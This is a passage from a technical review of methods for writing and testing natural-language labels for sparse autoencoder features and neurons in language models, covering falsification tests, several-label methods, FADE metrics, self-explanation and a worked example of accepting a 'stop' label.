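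When Wang and colleagues kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, the correlation between an SAE's label score and its percentage improvement in steering was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. This conclusion is too strong, because they measured the percentage improvement rather than the steering score after selection, and an SAE that already steered well has less room for a large percentage gain. Both correlations also compare whole SAEs, so they can't show whether the better-labelled features within one SAE steer better.

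Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, come closer to testing individual features. They had AI agents search an SAE with 131,072 features for the one that best represented a concept, such as Portuguese text. On a 100-point measure of whether the feature fires on the concept and not on similar texts, the best agent scored 92.9, close to the 98.9 of features chosen by experts. For steering, the best agent scored only 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts' features. The agents could measure activations but could not try steering before they submitted an answer, so they had the same kind of evidence as an ordinary explainer. The experts had an advantage because some of their features came from public lists of features known to steer well.

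A feature's effect may also change with the context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B and compared how each removal changed the scores of possible next tokens across many prompts. Few features had a consistent effect. Features involved in recalling facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects that varied in only a few ways. Features involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt had scattered effects, as we would expect when the word to copy is different each time. A list of promoted words cannot describe a copying feature of this kind. Its label would have to name the operation, which an explainer is unlikely to guess from either short activating texts or output tokens.

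## Methods that test or revise a label before it is accepted

An ordinary explainer writes a label once and gets no feedback on it. Researchers have tried to add feedback by searching for texts that would prove the label wrong, writing separate labels for separate patterns, or checking whether the label or the feature is at fault. Others have a language model describe the feature's direction without using activating texts, which avoids some errors but introduces new ones.

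### Counterexamples and close negatives

In OpenAI's original project, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples to a label, measured the neuron's real activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the label based on the results. This raised the labels' scores.

This method is weak because GPT-4 has to generate the counterexample. For the "stop" feature, it would probably generate "bus stop". For a feature that activates on words beginning with "sta" but not on "state", it would be much less likely to generate "state".

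Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use a similarity measure to find hard negatives of the kind described earlier. The choice of negatives can greatly change a label's score. In the earlier example, the label "the word 'stop'" scored about 0.995 against random texts. If every negative contained "stop", a scorer would wrongly accept them all, and the label's balanced accuracy would be ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5.

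They also replace the single phrase with a structured label made of components, and refine it through a tree of alternatives. Each component can be tested separately, so one bad component doesn't have to invalidate the whole label. The tree allows several revisions to be considered at once. For "stop", one branch might add "after 'don't'" and another "in commands", and the search could drop whichever performed worse. They report that both changes improved the labels, and that the close negatives exposed biases in existing methods.

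Close negatives have drawbacks too. A similarity measure that mostly follows topic might return texts about quitting but not the bus stop example. A correct label can also fail if the feature is unreliable, as in the feature-sensitivity tests described earlier. Because the negatives are unusually hard, the share that a label wrongly accepts is weak evidence of its precision on ordinary text.

### Attempts to refute "reasoning" features

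Researchers sometimes choose a label first, then look for features that fit it. They compare text in which a model reasons step by step with ordinary text, and call the features that differ most between the two "reasoning features". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tried to prove such labels wrong.

1. **Find candidates.** For each SAE, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two kinds of text. They measured the difference in standard deviations.
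2. **Insert cue words.** They found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly, such as "wait" or "let", and inserted a few into ordinary web text.
3. **Write counterexamples.** If the cues had a negligible effect, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature detected. It then wrote ordinary text to activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning text to switch it off.

Inserting cues raised activation by at least 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect, in 45 to 90% of the candidates, depending on the model, layer and dataset. In the main experiments, 23 to 66% of candidates showed effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

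Gemini then looked for counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features. Ordinary text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the top reasoning example did, and a paraphrase counted if it activated the feature less than 5% as strongly. One of the ordinary texts was a complaint about a noisy coffee machine, written in the chatty style of a model thinking aloud. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classed 236 as false positives with high confidence.

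Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour cues. They write an activation as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as "wait", and g is everything else about the reasoning, spread evenly over m other directions. In an idealised SAE with a sparsity penalty λ, the share of the second part that survives is at most

√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) ÷ u, where u = λ√m ÷ 2b

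If λ is half of b, the limit is 48% for 16 directions, 5% for 64 and under 0.01% for 256. The cue loses only λ/2, however many directions the rest occupies. The model leaves out how real SAEs learn their directions, so it shows only that sparsity could have this effect.

The experiments make a strong case against calling these features "reasoning", but the test may be too strict to pass. A feature that tracks reasoning could still respond to "therefore", since the word is good evidence of reasoning. Gemini also had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. If it made 50 attempts at one kind, and the feature had a 90% chance of behaving correctly on each, Gemini would still find at least three counterexamples 89% of the time. The main experiments include no feature already known to track its concept, so we can't tell whether such a feature would pass.

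Gemini proposed each explanation, wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgment, but the activations it had to produce were measured on the subject model. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning might be spread over many features, which their test of single features would miss. They later published the work as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026).

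The researchers' small steering test adds little. They amplified three features and describe the changes in accuracy as minimal or slightly negative. But with one feature amplified, accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. They added twice the feature's maximum activation, which may have damaged the model's output.

### Several labels for one neuron

A label can also fail a test because the neuron is polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides the label before revising it. GPT-4o writes long draft explanations from strongly activating texts and splits them into single conditions. Software then groups the conditions by similarity, and each group supplies one label. GPT-4o rewrites each label for up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round, and keeps the candidate with the highest simulation score.

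The test covered 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. Neurons received an average of 2.2 to 5.5 labels, depending on the layer. Rewriting raised the average correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. The baseline was the same process without rewriting, so the comparison can't show that several labels predict better than one.

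Some of the gain could be luck. Five rounds of eight produce 40 candidates. If all were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest score would still be about 0.065 above the average. Liu and colleagues choose the winners on held-out texts, but this removes the problem only if they calculate the final scores on other held-out texts that were not used to choose the winners.

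The published examples raise a different doubt. An older method's label for one Llama neuron covers the names of American cities and lists eight, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. All eight are university towns. NeuronScope gives the neuron three labels:

- the token "Rolla"
- towns linked to notable institutions
- any town, city or populated place in the world, in any language or script

The third label includes the other two, so these aren't three separate meanings. It also covers far more than eight American university towns. The method defines a neuron's behaviour by the texts that activate it strongly, and a test on such texts gives little reason to reject a label that is too broad.

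The number of labels depends partly on how the explainer writes, because the software groups GPT-4o's sentences rather than the activating texts. For another neuron, the first draft names calculation as a strong trigger, but the six final labels concern code, comments and the plus sign, and none mentions calculation. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* avoids this by grouping the texts first. With either method, someone still has to check that each label covers activating texts that the others miss.

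### Separating a bad label from a mixed feature

Puri and colleagues built FADE to find out why a label and a feature don't match. It has four measures, including clarity, which uses new texts written from the label.

- **Responsiveness:** a language model rates natural texts for whether they express the labelled concept. The measure compares activations on texts that clearly do with those that clearly don't.
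- **Purity:** this uses the same rated texts, but asks how far the strongest activations belong to the labelled concept alone.
- **Faithfulness:** they change the feature's value and measure how much more often the model writes about the concept.

Clarity and responsiveness have the same formula:

|2 × P(a text with the concept activates the feature more than one without it) − 1|

Purity is average precision, which is the precision at each activation threshold, averaged as recall rises. Purity can be low even when responsiveness is high. Suppose that ten texts out of 1,000 fit the label, and that the feature fires most strongly on ten unrelated texts, then on the ten that fit, and hardly at all on the rest. Responsiveness is 0.98, because the fitting texts activate the feature more strongly than 980 of the other 990 do. Purity is only 0.33, because the ten strongest activations are on unrelated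 texts.

The combination of FADE scores suggests the source of the problem. The "belt" label described earlier has low clarity but high responsiveness and purity, so it needs more precise wording. Another label captures a feature's main concept but has low purity, which points to a polysemantic feature. A label that is too broad tends to score low on both responsiveness and purity. If every score is low, the label could be wrong or the feature could have no pattern, and FADE can't distinguish between the two.

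Better labelling accounts for part of the problem. For one SAE with about 16,000 features, Puri and colleagues compared Neuronpedia's labels with their own.

| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

They had used FADE to improve their prompt, so the comparison favours their labels. In an SAE four times larger, the clarity of their labels fell to 0.46, while purity fell only to 0.66. This fits the earlier point that larger SAEs have more specific features.

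FADE also shows that a high score on one metric doesn't guarantee high scores on others. Puri and colleagues took neuron labels from another group and kept the 10% with the best simulation scores. Clarity and responsiveness barely improved, and purity got worse.

The measures also have faults. One is that the formula uses an absolute value, so a label scores a perfect 1 if its texts always activate the neuron less than ordinary texts do. This lets FADE credit neurons that represent a concept with negative values, but it would mislead a reader who expects the neuron to fire. Another is that responsiveness and purity depend on a language model's ratings. GPT-4o mini, the usual rater, disagreed with GPT-4o on 6.6% of the texts that GPT-4o judged irrelevant. That is about 16,000 texts, compared with the 19,716 that GPT-4o judged clear examples.

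Every FADE measure starts from a label. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, argue that scores based on labels make it hard to separate the quality of the explanation from the interpretability of the feature. They adapt existing tests to work without an explanation. If a feature does well on such a test but its label scores badly, the problem is more likely to be the label than the feature.

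### Labels read from a feature's direction

In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) describe a method they call self-explanation. They ask the subject model for the meaning of the word "X", but replace the model's activations at "X" with the feature's direction, multiplied by a chosen scale. The model then completes a sentence that begins "The meaning of the word". Because the model isn't given any activating texts, an unrepresentative sample of them can't mislead it.

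If the scale is too low, the model gives a range of contradictory meanings, and if it is too high, the model writes something generic, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". Both kinds of answer are confabulations caused by the strength of the intervention, not by a shortage of examples. The wording of the prompt can also affect the answer. One user got explanations about letters of the alphabet at high scales, apparently because the placeholder was the letter X.

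Kharlapenko and colleagues chose a scale by combining how similar the model's later activations were to the feature's direction with how certain the model was about the first word of its answer. They then compared self-explanations with Neuronpedia's labels for features of Gemma 2B. They took 100 features where Llama 70B judged that the two disagreed, and decided by hand which was right. They did this twice, the second time with a stricter standard for the self-explanations.

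| Correct explanation | Forgiving standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation only | 33 | 20 |
| Neuronpedia label only | 9 | 21 |
| Both | 35 | 39 |
| Neither | 15 | 15 |
| Feature hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

Self-explanation does much better than the Neuronpedia labels under the forgiving standard, but the two are level under the strict one. The result depends on how generously a person reads a plausible answer, which is plausibility bias in the reader. The judgements also shifted in other ways, because the number of features where both methods were judged correct rose, and a stricter standard can't cause that by itself. The Neuronpedia labels were a weak baseline, since GPT-3.5 wrote them from only a few examples, while self-explanation had up to 32 attempts per feature.

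Self-explanation has particular trouble with features that respond to spelling. One feature fires on words that start with "Char", but the model explained it as a gift, presumably from "charity", and as something beautiful or charming. These answers alone would suggest a feature about kindness or beauty. A second prompt, which asks the model to repeat "X" four times, partly recovered the token. When this prompt fails, it usually produces a blank or the word "repeat", so the failure is easy to notice.

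Meng and colleagues train a model for the task. Their SAEVerbalizer adds a feature's direction v to the activations h at certain positions in a fixed prompt:

h′ = h + α n v

where v has length 1, n is the average length of the activations there, and α sets the strength. They then train the later layers of a Gemma 3 model to write the feature's Neuronpedia label. With 48,000 training pairs, the largest model's answers agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for 52% of unseen features, up from under 2% before training. Agreement was lower for features in later layers, at about 27% in layer 53 even with 24,000 pairs.

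Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can agree with a label and still be wrong, and they warn that the model may inherit errors from the labels it learned from. Sometimes the model's description is more accurate than the label. It described one feature as "forever", where Neuronpedia had "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the feature's strongest activations were consistently on the word "forever".

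The training data may also encourage confabulation by including only features with a clear meaning. Meng and colleagues kept only features whose examples shared a coherent pattern and whose labels were specific. This filter removes many bad labels, but training on the remaining features does little to teach the model to answer that a direction has no clear meaning.

Two experiments by Meng and colleagues show how readily the model assigns a meaning to a direction. When they added the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and for coffee, the model wrote "love of coffee". When they reversed the direction of a feature labelled "lessons learned", it wrote "lesson plan". They see these results as signs that the model has learned how directions relate to each other, and they may be right. But SAE features normally have no negative values, so "lesson plan" describes something that the feature never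 does. Their main experiments don't include a useful control, which would be to give the model random directions and count how many receive a confident label.

Natural language autoencoders are a newer source of labels. One model describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from the description. Neuronpedia has tried feeding feature directions to the first model, although that model was trained on whole activations, which normally contain many features at once.

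In a small informal trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled 40 features of Gemma 3 27B from descriptions of the model's activations. For each feature, it was given a description of the activation at the peak of each of the five texts that activated the feature most strongly, and was asked to find what the descriptions had in common. These labels scored about as well as labels written from the texts themselves, but both were close to chance on detection and fuzzing, so the trial doesn't show that either method works. The labels from descriptions often named vague grammatical situations, such as "truncated phrases requiring completion". Because each description covers everything in the activation, Claude may have picked up a theme that belonged to other features.

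There are clear cases of confabulation in self-explanation and reasons to expect it from the trained methods, but we have no measured rate for any of them. These methods make different errors from ordinary explainers, so Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest reading both kinds of label. If the labels disagree, at least one needs checking, and activations on real text can help show which is wrong.

### A worked test of the "stop" label

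A tester can combine the tests above into a rule for accepting labels. In this example, which uses invented counts, the "stop" feature now also has some weak activations that fit no obvious pattern. The tester decides in advance to accept a label only if its precision and recall both reach 80%.

The explainer's first label is "the word 'stop'". The tester draws 200 random texts that contain the word, and the feature fires on 24 of them, so precision is 12%. In 20 of the 24, "don't" or "won't" comes before "stop". The tester narrows the label to "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", which has a precision of 90%, and then looks for texts that almost fit the new label but break one of its conditions.

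| Near miss | Texts | Feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "can't" or "never" | 50 | 41 |
| "stop" in other contexts, such as "the bus stop" | 50 | 1 |
| "don't" or "won't" before another verb, such as "don't leave" | 50 | 2 |

The first row shows that the new label is too narrow. The tester changes it to "'stop' after a negative, such as 'don't', 'won't', 'can't' or 'never'". They then draw 200 new matching texts and 20 new activating texts from each decile, so that the revised label isn't graded on the texts used to write it.

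| Decile | Covered by "stop" (of 20) | Covered by "don't/won't stop" (of 20) | Covered by final label (of 20) | Final label: matching texts that fire this strongly or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (strongest) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10% |
| 9 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| 8 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 30% |
| 7 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 40% |
| 6 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 50% |
| 5 | 20 | 17 | 20 | 60% |
| 4 | 20 | 14 | 19 | 70% |
| 3 | 17 | 10 | 16 | 78% |
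| 2 | 13 | 7 | 11 | 84% |
| 1 (weakest) | 10 | 6 | 8 | 88% |
| **Overall recall** | **90%** | **75%** | **87%** | |
| **Overall precision** | **12%** | **90%** | **88%** | |

The last column gives precision for different definitions of "firing". The feature fires at any strength on 88% of matching texts and reaches decile 6 on 50%. Even a perfect label would score 50% at decile 6, because half of a feature's activations are weaker than that.

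The final label passes both thresholds, so the tester keeps it. But it covers only 19 of the 40 texts in the two weakest deciles, and the published label should state that limit. The tester should also read the 26 activating texts that the label misses. If most were about giving up smoking, the tester would split the label and test "quitting smoking" separately. If they had nothing in common, a second label would be a guess. The tester would reject the label if precision and recall both stayed low after revision, or if a label borrowed from another feature scored as well.

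With 200 texts, a measured precision of 88% means the true precision is plausibly between 83 and 92%. Estimates for single deciles are much rougher: 8 texts out of 20 are compatible with a true recall of about 20 to 60%. A tester who needs to rely on weak activations should therefore sample more of them.

The "stop" label is also unusually easy to test, because a simple search finds the matching texts. If the label were "irony" and one text in 10,000 fitted it, a language model would have to read about two million texts to find 200. Having a model write the texts would take far less computation, but it would test the feature on the kind of irony the model writes.

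When every label in an SAE is tested, some worthless ones can pass by chance. If 16,384 worthless labels each had a 1% chance of passing, about 164 would pass. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* addresses the same problem for causal tests. Khera switches each feature off in paired runs and builds up an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the feature has no effect. The e-value of a feature with no effect therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the researcher checks after every run and stops when the result looks good.

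To limit the expected share of false discoveries to α when testing m features, the researcher accepts the largest group of k features whose e-values are all at least m ÷ (αk). With 16,384 features and a 10% limit, accepting 1,000 would require each to have an e-value of at least about 164. Khera's procedure tests whether a feature is causally necessary, so a necessary feature would pass even with the wrong label. A version that tests labels would need to use evidence from matching texts and near misses instead.
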